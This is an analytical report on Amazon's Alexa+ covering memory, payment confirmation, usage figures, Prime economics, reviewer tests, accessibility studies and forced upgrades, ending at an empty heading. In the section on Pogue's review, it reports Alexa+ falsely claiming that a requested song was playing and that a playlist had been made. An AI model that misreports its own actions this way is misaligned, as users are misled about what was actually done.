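Alexa+ has to retain information over two periods. Within a conversation, it needs a record of what the customer has just said. At the Japanese event, the presenter asked for rain jackets and then told Alexa+ to put "the second one" in her shopping cart, a request it could interpret only by using the earlier list.

Other information has to last for weeks or months. According to Amazon, Alexa+ stores the facts customers give it, looks for patterns in what they do, and sometimes asks them to confirm a preference.

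Amazon says little about how the storage works. In the usual method, software separate from the model saves the facts, finds the relevant ones when a new request arrives and adds them to the text the model receives. The model itself doesn't change after each conversation. Amazon's description of a system that "incorporates these affinities" into responses fits this method.

As an example, Rausch said his daughter had used Alexa.com to study chemical symbols, then asked the kitchen Echo the next morning which ones she had been getting wrong.

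In the restaurant example, if Alexa+ remembers the customer's favourite restaurant and usual dinner time, it could suggest both instead of asking. Patterns are less reliable than facts someone has stated, though, especially on a speaker the whole family uses, where three sushi orders may only mean that a teenager had friends over.

### What Alexa+ must confirm before it spends money

For local services such as a manicure, Alexa+ confirms the details with the customer before it books, as Amazon explains in Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*. Purchases have a stricter procedure. A developer guide from Amazon covers payments to outside companies and reserves this part of the process for Alexa+. Companies must not build their own card forms or ask for a PIN. The purchase goes through these stages:

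1. The customer says something like "buy this". In some services they can also tap a button on the screen.
2. Alexa+ opens a checkout session with the company, which calculates the price, tax and any delivery cost.
3. Alexa+ handles the choice of card, the voice PIN (a code that the customer speaks) and the confirmation of the purchase.
4. Alexa+ tells the company to complete the sale.

The customer can pay with a card from their Amazon wallet or one they have already saved with the company. Alexa+ sends an encrypted substitute or a reference to the saved card, never the full card number.

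Amazon also guards against double charges. Each attempt to complete a sale carries a unique code, and the company must keep the result for at least 24 hours. If the same request arrives again, the company returns the first result instead of charging the card again.

The guide doesn't specify whether every customer has to use a voice PIN. Without one, a child or guest in a shared home might be able to confirm a purchase. The guide also doesn't cover orders from Amazon's own store, so its rules may not apply there.

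Most restaurant bookings cost nothing when they are made, so the customer in the example might never reach the checkout. Some restaurants require a card to hold a table, and the booking service returns a specific error if none is available.

After Alexa+ places an order with an outside service, the company that provides the service emails the customer a confirmation, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. For tickets, Alexa+ also confirms the booking aloud and adds it to the customer's calendar, according to Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+*. A customer who finds a mistake in a purchase from an outside service has to contact that company, even though Alexa+ placed the order.

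## Amazon's figures on use, and what the free offer may earn it

Amazon wrote in October 2026 that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences". That figure probably includes many people who have only used a shopping assistant in Amazon's store, so the number using Alexa+ is probably smaller.

The table gives Amazon's main claims about use in 2026. The February wording comes from Amazon's US release page, the July wording from its second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026), and the October wording from its announcement of new devices. The August claim is as Mehta reported it.

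| Date | Number of users | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | "tens of millions joined our Early Access program" | "interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much overall" |
| 30 July | "hundreds of millions of customers now using new Alexa experiences" | – |
| 19 August | "millions of users" on Fire TV | Roughly doubled compared with the original Alexa |
| 28 October | "Hundreds of millions" of customers, using "the new Alexa experiences" | Customers talk to Alexa "two to three times more" |

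It isn't clear whether the number of users on Fire TV doubled or only their usage. Mehta wrote that the number of users had doubled, but the summary of the same article refers to usage, which could also double if the same people asked more questions. Either way, the free Fire TV offer can't explain the increase, because Amazon only announced it that day.

### What "hundreds of millions" may include

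In May 2026 Amazon combined Alexa+ with Rufus, its shopping chatbot, to make an assistant called Alexa for Shopping. It works in Amazon's shopping app and on its website, and Amazon said at the launch that customers could use it without Prime or an Echo.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the July earnings call that more than 350 million shoppers had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous 12 months (Retail Dive, 2026). That is slightly more than the population of the United States, so the figure almost certainly includes people in other countries. Most of those 12 months came before May, when Rufus took the Alexa name, so some of these shoppers may have used it only as Rufus.

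Amazon doesn't define "new Alexa experiences" in its July results, but it uses the phrase in the same paragraph as a statistic about Alexa for Shopping. If Amazon counts Alexa for Shopping users, they are enough to bring the total to hundreds of millions, even if nobody speaks to an Echo.

Alexa+ had tens of millions of Early Access users in February, so it would have had to grow very fast to reach that number alone. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a market research firm, estimated at the time that Prime had more than 200 million individual members in the US, GeekWire reported. It is possible but seems unlikely that Alexa+ had 200 million users by July, because nearly all of those members, or a great many people in the trials abroad, would have had to use it.

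In its financial results, Amazon uses "customers" to mean accounts created when someone places an order, so a family that shares an Echo could count as one customer and a person with two accounts as two. The definition also has no minimum for Alexa use, so someone who asked one question in a year might count the same as someone who talks to Alexa every morning.

Amazon told advertisers in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) that Alexa+ was "available across hundreds of millions of devices". This count of devices is easy to confuse with Amazon's count of customers. A home with four Echo speakers would add four to the device total, even if nobody there had ever used Alexa+.

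### How automatic upgrades raise the count

Amazon has switched some members' devices to Alexa+ without their asking, and some have complained. After the switch, a person who sets a timer, as they have for years, becomes an Alexa+ user and may not have noticed the change.

The number of users therefore mainly measures how widely Amazon has released Alexa+. It also rises when Amazon adds a country, and Amazon added seven between the February and July figures. The automatic upgrades on Fire TV came too late to affect the July figure, but they will probably raise the count further.

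Two figures would help show whether people prefer Alexa+: how many switch back to the original Alexa when they can, and how many still use Alexa+ for something new after three months. The first could understate dissatisfaction, since some members who dislike the upgrade may not know how to reverse it.

### Why people may talk to Alexa more

Amazon said in its October announcement that people talk to Alexa "two to three times more", but did not say in that sentence what it was comparing this with. GeekWire had already reported the same range in February, based on Early Access, as a comparison with the same customers' use of the original Alexa.

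If the range stayed the same while Alexa+ spread from volunteers to everyone else, that would be notable. But Amazon may simply have repeated the earlier figure.

Early volunteers are likely to use Alexa+ more than members whom Amazon switched to it. They asked for it, and some bought a new Echo Show to get it. They probably also had more smart lights and other devices to control, and more patience with mistakes. A member who uses an Echo only as a kitchen radio has less reason to start talking to it more often.

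Suppose, for example, that keen households make 10 requests a day with the original Alexa and other households make 4. If the keen households all move to Alexa+ and the others don't, Alexa+ households will make 2.5 times as many requests as the rest, even if the new assistant doesn't change anyone's habits.

GeekWire's wording suggests that Amazon compared each household with its own past use, which avoids this mistake but still shows only how volunteers responded. Novelty can also raise use for a while. Amazon told GeekWire that use kept growing from week to week instead of falling after the initial excitement. That reasonably answers the concern about novelty, provided the average includes people who stopped using Alexa+.

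Some of the increase may also come from longer conversations, including unsuccessful ones, rather than from people finding more uses for Alexa. With the original Alexa, a person could set a timer with a single request. To book a table with Alexa+, they might name a restaurant, choose a time and confirm the details, which could count as three or four interactions. Repeating a request that Alexa+ misunderstood could count too.

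Still, I would not dismiss the increase.

People rarely keep talking to a device they get nothing from, and misunderstandings alone probably wouldn't explain a doubling in use among tens of millions of people.

Rausch, who then ran Alexa, gave GeekWire another internal figure, that 76% of what customers do with Alexa+ is unavailable in any other AI. His examples included smart home controls and music discovery. The original Alexa could already control lights and play music, so the figure may be high partly because people still use Alexa+ much as they used its predecessor. Amazon wrote on its release page that customers "continue to rely on Alexa as they always did", alongside the new uses.

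### Comparison with ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, mainly ChatGPT, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by 28 October, according to PPC Land. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, CNA reported in October.

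These figures measure different things. OpenAI's weekly figure is larger than Google's monthly one, even though it is harder to reach, because someone who opens an app once a month is missing from most weekly counts. A person can set up a Muse account and never return, but they do have to set it up, whereas a Prime member can be upgraded to Alexa+ automatically. Amazon gives no period for its "hundreds of millions".

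ChatGPT and Gemini are clearly larger than Alexa+ on these figures. The same comparison can't be made with Muse, because Muse was new and Amazon's total covers more than one product.

### Members who join or stay

Rausch told GeekWire that the Prime benefit was for people who use AI tools but can't or don't want to pay for a subscription. He mentioned students who switch between chatbots as they reach each free version's limits. If unlimited use of Alexa+ persuades some of them to join or keep Prime, Amazon earns their membership fees.

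Amazon has published one figure on this. In its July results, it said that US customers who have tried Alexa+ join Prime at a "nearly 25% higher rate". This is a relative increase, so if 4 in 100 people would otherwise join in a given period, about 5 in 100 of those who tried Alexa+ would. Amazon doesn't give the usual rate in the results, so nobody outside the company can convert the percentage into a number of members.

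The figure also doesn't show that Alexa+ caused the difference. People who try it are more likely to already own an Echo and shop at Amazon, and both make them more likely to join Prime anyway. Alexa+ probably does cause some of the difference, because anyone who wants it on an Echo can get it for less by joining Prime than by paying for it alone. Amazon could test this by giving Alexa+ to a random group of customers and comparing them with a group that had to wait.

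The 25% figure covers only new sign-ups, but whether existing members stay matters more. If the estimate of more than 200 million individual members is about right, well over half the US population already has access to Prime, which leaves fewer people to recruit.

Amazon's subscription revenue doesn't settle the matter. It was $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 12% from a year earlier. Excluding currency effects, growth was already 12% in the last quarter of 2025, before the general release, and was the same in each of the next two quarters. But this revenue also includes separate video, music, audiobook and e-book subscriptions. Amazon would need about 2.7 million additional members, each paying $14.99 a month for the whole quarter, to raise the growth rate by one percentage point, so rounding could easily hide a smaller gain.

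### How many extra members would cover the cost

Amazon doesn't report what Alexa+ costs to run, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose serving each member costs $1 a month and membership fees are the only gain. Amazon would then spend $100 a month for every 100 members. To cover that, it would need the $14.99 monthly fees of at least seven extra members, which total $104.93. So about 7 of every 100 members would have to be people who would have left, or never joined, without Alexa+.

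The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Members who pay annually bring in only $11.58 a month. Extra members also add to Amazon's delivery and video costs, so the last column is based on the assumption that only $5 of each monthly fee remains after those costs.

| Cost of Alexa+ per member per month | Extra members needed per 100, at $14.99 | At $11.58 | If $5 remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
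| $0.50 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| $1.00 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| $2.00 | 14 | 18 | 40 |

The relevant cost is what Amazon spends on Alexa+ beyond what it spent running the original Alexa. Many members will hardly use Alexa+, which lowers the average cost per member. Even so, keeping 7 extra members per 100 is a lot for one benefit among many. If the cost is close to $1, Amazon probably needs other income from the offer.

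Amazon can afford to wait for that income. If each member cost Amazon $1 a month, 200 million members would cost $2.4 billion a year, or $600 million a quarter. This estimate is probably too high, since several individual members can share one paid membership. Amazon (2026) reported on 29 October that its operating income was $28.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company could lose money on Alexa+ for years, so continuing the offer is not evidence that it covers its costs.

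### More shopping

Amazon said in July that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend on average over 40% more per order than those who don't. People are more likely to ask for advice about a $300 vacuum cleaner than a tube of toothpaste, so Alexa users' orders might be larger even if the advice didn't affect what they bought. Because the figure is per order, it also rises when a customer combines two small orders into one, even if they spend no more in total.

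Amazon's earlier figures for Rufus have a similar weakness. Amazon reported that customers who used Rufus while shopping were over 60% more likely to buy something. But a person who asks whether a tent will fit four people is probably already closer to buying one than someone who is browsing.

Jassy went further on the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*. He said Rufus was on track to deliver more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales that would not have happened without it. This kind of claim is more useful, if Amazon measured it well. But Amazon keeps only part of such sales as profit. At the 7.9% operating margin of its North American business in the second quarter of 2026, $10 billion of revenue would produce about $790 million in operating profit.

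None of this is a direct return on the Prime offer, because people can use Alexa for Shopping without Prime. Free Alexa+ could add to it by getting members used to asking Alexa for things, such as when they run out of coffee in the kitchen.

### Advertising

Amazon's advertising revenue is already far larger than the hypothetical cost of Alexa+. It was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $78.0 billion over 12 months, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026). An increase of about 3% in the 12-month figure would bring in the $2.4 billion a year from the example above, before any costs of selling the ads.

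Amazon planned early on to put advertising in Rufus. Fortune (2025) reported that projections for the chatbot included revenue from ads inside its answers. Since the merger, Amazon has promoted Alexa for Shopping to advertisers as a service that lets customers ask questions from the main search bar, where many purchases start.

Amazon doesn't divide its advertising revenue by type of ad, as Rijo notes, so Alexa's contribution is unknown. The drop in growth from 26% in the second quarter to 11% in the third has little to do with Alexa. Amazon attributed the drop mainly to Prime Day, its annual sale, which moved from July to June in most large countries.

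Advertising may be the easiest way for Amazon to cover the cost, but it could also undermine the offer. A customer who asks for the best kettle may trust Alexa+ less if a manufacturer has paid for a place in the answer. If members stop asking, Amazon loses the ad revenue and perhaps some sales too.

### Device sales and past losses

A better assistant may persuade people to buy new hardware. The Echo Dot that Amazon announced in October costs $99.99, and the Echo Studio costs $219.99, or $249.99 with a camera. A $12 profit on an Echo Dot would cover a year of Alexa+ at the hypothetical cost of $1 a month.

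Alexa+ works on most older Echo devices and on phones, so members don't need to buy anything to use it. This makes the Prime benefit more generous but gives members less reason to buy a new speaker.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, from internal documents, that Amazon's devices division had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon had expected to make money from what people did with their Echo speakers, but many people mostly used them for free things such as alarms and the weather.

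Frequent use of the original Alexa didn't bring in enough income to prevent those losses, though they came before Alexa+ and don't show what the business earns or loses now. Alexa+ can do more tasks that lead to a purchase, such as ordering dinner or comparing products, but a long conversation about homework brings in nothing directly and probably costs Amazon more than setting an alarm did.

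## Tests by reviewers and researchers: how often Alexa+ gets things right

The technology reviewer David Pogue reports in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* that Alexa+ did about half of 135 tasks correctly in a test in the summer of 2026. He seems to be the only reviewer who has published a count. Others used the assistant for a week or longer and described what happened, and some liked it far more than he did.

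Pogue probably ran the test in July 2026, since Alexa+ told him about a delivery on 6 July (but ignored one from the previous day) and he expected Apple's AI version of Siri to reach iPhones "this fall". Alexa+ had been generally released in the US about five months earlier, so he tested the finished product, not the trial version.

He used a new 11-inch Echo Show that Amazon had lent him. He connected it to thermostats, Ring cameras, Sonos speakers and a television, and to his accounts for email, Uber, Grubhub and other services. Many of the tasks came from Amazon's own marketing page, "50+ things to try with Alexa+". He also posted a video of the session on YouTube, so readers can check his scoring.

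### What worked and what failed

The table gives examples from Pogue's account. He didn't publish a separate score for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Reading out a day's events, moving a meeting | – |
| General questions | Finding a train to New York, the latest case count in a disease outbreak | Whether to walk or drive to a car wash |
| Rides and food | Ordering an Uber | A Grubhub order, which got stuck on one question |
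| Television | Starting a named film on Prime Video | Naming an actor's other films |
| Music | Named songs, once he had reconnected Spotify | Named songs before that, a themed playlist |
| Video search | – | A video about bicycle valves (Alexa+ offered news about Iran) |
| Ring cameras | Showing the live picture when someone rang the bell | Finding a recent delivery, playing the recording |
| Smart home | Reading the temperature of a room | Changing it |
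| Home services | – | Finding an urgent plumber |
| Shopping | – | The price of a laptop, gifts for a 21-year-old son |

Pogue called the calendar functions "rock-solid" and ordering an Uber by voice "amazing". His worst trouble was with music, which people have asked Alexa for since 2014. When he requested Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", Alexa+ played two other jazz recordings, then nothing for 23 seconds. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that Alexa+ was treating his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't let people choose individual songs. The requests worked after he removed the account and added it again.

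A wrong account setting caused that problem, but Alexa+ made it much harder to find. It told him the right song was playing when it wasn't. It also said it had made a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, then played the finale of *Company*. Alexa+ can only make playlists like this on Amazon Music, but it didn't tell him that.

False reports of success are worse than refusals. If Alexa+ wrongly says it has locked the door, the user may go to bed with it unlocked, while a refusal wastes only a few seconds. Amazon's aim of leaving customers with "no dead ends" may make such false reports more common, though Pogue's examples can't prove it.

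The plumber request failed for a simpler reason. Alexa+ asked when he needed the work done and displayed four possible answers. He said "ASAP", one of the four, and it replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq", apparently having heard the basketball player's name. Pogue pointed out that the software could have listened for only those four answers.

Alexa+ couldn't send text messages for him, although Amazon's lunch example from 2025 had included one. Amazon told him the function was coming soon. He also tried four times, on different days, to get the custom podcast episode that Amazon advertises, and never received one.

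Amazon replied that "this account does not reflect the experience most customers are having". Its engineers went through Pogue's request history with his permission, and it had begun to fix several of the bugs and was investigating others. Pogue may well have been unlucky, since he connected many devices and accounts at once and each connection can go wrong. But Amazon's statement gave no success rate, although the company presumably has the records to estimate one, and "most customers" would still be accurate if four in ten had similar trouble.

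### What "about half" can show

Chance alone makes Pogue's result uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. If Alexa+ has a 50% chance of success at each of the 135 tasks, and the tasks don't affect each other, the standard error (how much a result typically varies by chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 135), or 4.3 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 42% to 58%.

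The real uncertainty is larger because Pogue wrote "about half", which could mean anything from 60 to 75 successes. That alone widens the range to 36% to 64%.

The tasks also weren't independent, because one wrong Spotify setting caused several to fail. If ten tasks failed only because of that setting, the score without the error would be about 57%. Related failures also make the score less precise than one from 135 independent tasks. If the 135 tasks were equivalent to only 60 independent ones, the range around 50% would be 37% to 63%.

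The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Pogue picked tasks to test whether Alexa+ could do what Amazon advertises. That is a fair way to judge the advertising, but most households ask for timers, music and the weather far more often than for custom podcasts.

The next table shows how much this could change the result, using hypothetical accuracy rates of 95% for ordinary requests and 30% for newer or more difficult ones.

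| Share of requests that are ordinary | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 92% |

The same assistant could therefore fail half the requests on a reviewer's list and fewer than one in ten of a family's requests. But if it got only 80% of ordinary requests right, the family in the last row would see a success rate of about 78%, which most people would find infuriating when trying to turn on a light. Prime members most need to know the success rate for ordinary requests, which Pogue's total doesn't show.

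His figure supports a narrower conclusion. Five months after the general release, Alexa+ would have failed more than a third of a list drawn largely from Amazon's suggestions, even at 64%.

### A longer home trial

The best evidence in favour of Alexa+ comes from Daniel Wroclawski's Consumer Reports article, *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*. Wroclawski got access in October 2025, during Early Access, and used the assistant at home with his family for at least several weeks. He mainly spoke to a first-generation Echo Show 15, which was four years old and slower than newer models. The original Alexa had become so unreliable in his home that he had started moving his smart devices to other systems, but he liked Alexa+ enough to stop.

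The biggest improvement was that he could phrase requests more loosely. He could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's exact name, and when he said the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. It also handled several commands in one sentence. When he asked for the garden lights to come on if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, it correctly built a routine that ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

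Alexa+ understood his five-year-old son almost every time, while the boy's pauses and repeated words had often confused the original Alexa.

Alexa+ got both addresses wrong when Wroclawski ordered an Uber, though it gave his home address correctly when he asked. It also named the wrong day for a snowstorm.

Two of the faults would have been hard to spot in a single session. Alexa+ didn't recognise a motorised curtain in the kitchen at first, but began to control it weeks later. It easily recalled a recipe he had uploaded, but two weeks later it didn't recognise what he was referring to and needed extra prompting to find it. Uploads hadn't worked at all when he first got Alexa+. A tester's score for either task would therefore have depended on the day.

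Consumer Reports says more than Pogue about everyday use of Alexa+, but Wroclawski didn't count successes and failures, and he tested an earlier version. The two accounts are compatible, because Alexa+ could understand people much better than its predecessor and still fail at many of the tasks Amazon advertises.

### Where the Early Access reviews agree

Early reviewers had "mixed feelings", according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ reviewer pans new AI*, but most found conversation much more natural than before. For Tom's Guide's *I upgraded to Alexa+ for my busy family*, Amanda Caswell spent a week using an Echo Show 21 with her family of five. She reported that Alexa+ followed her even when she changed the subject mid-sentence. Like Wroclawski, she found that it coped well with a small child, in her case a four-year-old.

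But Caswell occasionally had to repeat herself several times, even in a quiet room, and the sound sometimes cut out. Del Rey, who used an eight-inch Echo Show for a few weeks in the summer of 2025, sometimes had to say "Alexa" again because the assistant treated a normal pause as the end of the conversation.

Reviewers disagreed about how Alexa+ compared with other chatbots. Consumer Reports rated its general knowledge on a par with ChatGPT's and Gemini's. Kevin Roose of The New York Times thought it lagged behind ChatGPT's voice mode, in an August 2025 review that The Star reprinted as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?*.

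Errands through other companies worked more often than not, but there are too few examples to calculate a rate. Uber rides worked for Del Rey and Pogue but went wrong for Wroclawski. Wroclawski and Roose both booked restaurant tables. Del Rey couldn't, because his sushi restaurant didn't use OpenTable, then the only booking service Alexa+ supported, so Alexa+ gave him the restaurant's phone number. He found cheap football tickets by voice, but it took four minutes, and he wondered whether using his phone would have been quicker.

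The most worrying reports concern things the original Alexa did well:

- Roose asked Alexa+ on an Echo Show 8 to cancel an alarm, as he had asked the original Alexa hundreds of times, and it ignored him.
- Del Rey heard that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. Pogue had a very similar problem a year later.
- A reviewer for Notebookcheck found that Alexa+ had deleted a timer, perhaps after picking up a snippet of conversation.
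- Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who tested Alexa+ for The Verge in autumn 2025, wrote that some basic features no longer worked reliably or needed new phrasing each time. Her coffee machine was a particular problem.

Tuohy's review was more balanced than the title of Tangermann's article about her test, *Amazon’s New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*. In a passage that Siegler quotes, she praised Alexa+ for suggesting, building and testing smart home routines with her in minutes. Notebookcheck's reviewer also considered the upgrade a clear step forward despite the lost timer.

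These reports are stronger evidence together than any one of them alone, because reviewers with different homes and devices had trouble with basic requests. They can't show how common the trouble is, because reviewers tend to remember failures more than successes, and Amazon has changed the assistant many times since 2025.

Alexa+ also got everyday facts wrong. It gave Caswell incorrect cinema prices and restaurant opening hours. When Roose asked for the cheese grater that the review site Wirecutter recommends, Alexa+ named a different one and said it was Wirecutter's choice. He noticed the mistake before ordering. Answers like these are worth checking before spending money or leaving the house.

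### Tests from autumn 2026

The newest reports don't settle whether Alexa+ has become more reliable. Martin Thalberg, who has used Alexa for years and owns several Echo devices, tried Alexa+ for a week in Germany and went back to the original. His account appeared in mobiFlip on 5 November 2026 as *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* ("I tested Alexa+ and switched it off again in exasperation after a week").

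For one reviewer, switching on a light with Alexa+ seemed to take forever, and it mixed up rooms, groups and devices. When he named a lamp and the brightness he wanted, it tried to turn up the heating. He would have preferred the old Alexa's plain reply that it didn't know how to help.

Thalberg's article is an opinion piece and gives no counts or timings. He also used a trial version in German, so his problems may not apply to the US release. Germany was still in Early Access at the end of November, according to *Echo Studio mit Home-Kamera und Echo Dot im Test*, Hüber's review of new Echo speakers for ComputerBase.

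De Looper (2026) tested the new Echo Dot in the US for BGR and published *Amazon Echo Dot (6th Gen) Review* on 13 November. Amazon promises faster Alexa+ responses from the speaker's chip and new AI accelerator, but he found the response times "adequate" and not especially quick.

The table lists the main hands-on tests by date. Only Pogue and de Looper tested Alexa+ in the US after its general release.

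| Reviewer | Date | Device | Length | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rey | July 2025 | 8-inch Echo Show | A few weeks | "Pretty good" |
| Roose | August 2025 | Echo Show 8 | – | Too unreliable to recommend |
| Tuohy, quoted by Siegler | Autumn 2025 | – | – | Good at routines, slow, unreliable at some basics |
| Caswell | Early Access | Echo Show 21 | One week | Very favourable |
| Wroclawski | From October 2025 | First-generation Echo Show 15 | At least several weeks | Much better than the original, with glitches |
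| Pogue | Summer 2026 | 11-inch Echo Show | 135 tasks | About half right |
| Thalberg | November 2026 | Several Echo devices, in Germany | One week | Went back to the original |
| de Looper | November 2026 | New Echo Dot | – | Adequate response times |

### How long people wait

Tuohy reported the longest waits, up to 15 seconds. Even asking for the weather or a song could mean waiting more than 10 seconds, which she called "tiresome". She guessed that lights and thermostats responded faster because Alexa+ controlled them over a local connection. Thalberg's lights responded slowly a year later, which doesn't fit that pattern, though he didn't time them.

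Notebookcheck's reviewer found that on older devices, even simple instructions took noticeably longer than before, but still only a few seconds. Readers of the review commented that the newest Echo devices were faster.

Rausch, the former head of Alexa, told Roose that in an early internal demonstration the new assistant took more than 30 seconds to play a song. Amazon has clearly improved on that. It is harder to tell whether Alexa+ is now as fast as the original, because reviewers rarely time responses and none seems to have timed both assistants on the same requests.

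In a laboratory study, an Echo Show running what appears to be the original Alexa responded on average two seconds after a spoken command (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026, *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*). The tasks were simple, such as changing the colour of a light. If a household is used to two seconds, a ten-second wait for the weather will feel like a fault even when the answer is right.

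### Studies with deaf users and an adult with Down syndrome

Accessibility researchers have studied Alexa more carefully than reviewers have, but their results seem to concern the original assistant. DeVries and colleagues, most of them at Gallaudet University in Washington, recruited 20 people who were deaf or hard of hearing and who used speech or were interested in speaking to voice assistants. The researchers don't state which version of Alexa they used, but they write that it "remains to be seen" how Alexa+ will perform, which implies that they tested the original.

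Each participant controlled an Echo Show in three ways, in varying order, and completed ten set tasks with each:

- They spoke to it directly.
- They spoke to a camera, and a researcher in another room repeated the command to Alexa in clearer speech.
- They built the command by pressing buttons on a tablet. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model, suggested the options.

| Method | Usability score out of 100 | Average time to a response | Found it easiest |
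|---|---|---|---|
| Own speech | 59.6 | 2 seconds | 35% |
| Researcher repeats the command | 62.5 | 5 seconds | 20% |
| Touch | 63.5 | 8–10 seconds | 45% |

The differences in usability scores were small enough to be chance. Alexa understood deaf speech surprisingly well. The researchers measured the word error rate, which compares the words a person spoke with those Alexa recognised. Ten of the 20 participants had no errors, and eight had error rates between 0.6% and 31%. Alexa couldn't understand any commands from the other two, and often didn't respond when they said the wake word.

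One participant had always avoided voice devices, assuming they were useless to deaf people, but now wanted to try one. Alexa was nearly perfect for some people and useless to others, so an average would hide this split.

DeVries and colleagues think the original Alexa's narrow range of commands helped it recognize speech. If only a few phrases make sense after "turn on the", the software can often work out a word it heard badly. Alexa+ accepts almost any sentence, so it has more ways to be wrong. But a language model can also use context to fill gaps, and two reviewers found that Alexa+ understood small children well. The study doesn't show which effect would be stronger for deaf speech.

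A second study, *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026), followed one woman with Down syndrome in Italy for nine months, using logs and recordings from a first-generation Echo Pop in her home. She usually spoke to it 600 to 850 times a month, mostly to play music or control the device. Senette presents the results as a baseline from before assistants based on language models became widespread.

She repeated about 20% of her commands after a failure at the start, but fewer than 10% by the end. Very short commands were the most likely to fail, and two-word phrases failed 49% of the time. Her results and Pogue's don't show that the original Alexa and Alexa+ are equally unreliable, because the users, languages and tasks were completely different.

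Part of the improvement may have come from the woman avoiding commands that never worked. She kept having trouble with notifications, for example, because the command required a word she didn't normally use. Alexa also lost track when she asked a follow-up question about the evening's TV programmes. Alexa+ should handle both better.

Reminders were the clearest success. She completed the task after 1,280 of 1,350 spoken prompts, or 95%, and took her medication after all 270 reminders for it. Her caregiver estimated that she had previously taken it about half the time. That estimate is rough and the study had no comparison group, but the change is large. Reminders are one of the simplest functions of a voice assistant, and they matter more to this user than any of the new features Amazon lists.

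Switching to Alexa+ could be a relief or a serious setback for someone who has spent months learning which phrases work. Senette recommends that future studies examine whether the newer assistants improve accessibility.

### A test that would settle the matter

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of Alexa+ with the original Alexa or with Gemini for Home, Google's competing assistant. Such a test would not be very expensive, because researchers could run much of it in one room with two Echo speakers of the same model.

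The speakers would need separate Amazon accounts, because the upgrade applies to all the Echo devices in a home. One account would have Alexa+ and the other the original Alexa, with the same lamps, thermostat and music subscription available to both. Gemini for Home runs on Google's hardware, so a comparison with it would test whole products and couldn't show whether a difference came from the assistant or the microphones.

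The researchers would then go through these steps:

1. Collect real requests from the histories of several hundred households that agree to share them, and choose a random sample. The common requests would then count as much in the test as they do at home.
2. Make a separate list of the new functions that Amazon advertises, and report that score on its own.
3. Record people of different ages and accents making the requests, including deaf speakers, and play the recordings to each assistant in random order. The recordings should be of human voices. DeVries and colleagues found that Alexa ignored the wake word from a synthetic one.
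4. Repeat each request on several days, since a language model can give a different answer each time.
5. Record what the lamp, speaker or calendar actually does and how long it takes. People who don't know which assistant they are judging should score the results.

The scoring should have at least four categories: right the first time, right after another attempt, failed and admitted it, and failed but claimed success. A pass-or-fail score would count Pogue's missing songs the same as an honest refusal.

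The test would also need more requests than Pogue's. Suppose the original Alexa gets 95% of ordinary requests right and Alexa+ gets 90%. In a home that makes ten requests a day, that is the difference between a failure every other day and one every day. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the researchers would need about this many requests for each assistant:

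(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

With 135 requests per assistant, the test would detect the difference about a third of the time. Because both assistants would get the same requests, a paired analysis would probably need somewhat fewer than 431 requests.

A laboratory can't reproduce Wroclawski's forgotten recipe or a family's change of habits, so a second part should take place in people's homes. Half the households would use Alexa+ for a month and then the original Alexa for the next, and the other half would do the reverse. The researchers should analyse the first week after each switch separately, because people who have spent ten years learning to talk to the original Alexa need time to change how they speak.

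## User reports and privacy audits: automatic upgrades, advertising and voice recordings

By late December 2025, Amazon was switching Prime members' Echo devices to Alexa+ without asking them, even though Alexa+ was still in Early Access, a trial phase. On 30 December, PiunikaWeb (2025) described complaints about the forced upgrade, and more appeared on Reddit in January.

VICE's *Amazon Is Annoying Its User Base With Automatic Alexa+ Updates* (2026) quotes the full notice that Amazon sent to members. Amazon told them that Alexa+ was free with Prime and that it would update the devices registered to their account. The upgrade would take a few minutes and would not "require any action from you". Members would then get a confirmation email, and they could return to the original Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

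The notice offered no way to refuse. People who preferred the original Alexa had to go through the upgrade and then undo it, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026).

VICE reported that the notice appeared on the Echo, while Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices* quotes nearly the same text from an email. Some people evidently missed both notices. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reports that many users only noticed the upgrade when the assistant's voice or answers changed. This could easily happen in a family, where the person who reads the Amazon emails may not be the one who uses the kitchen Echo.

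### Whether members can still go back

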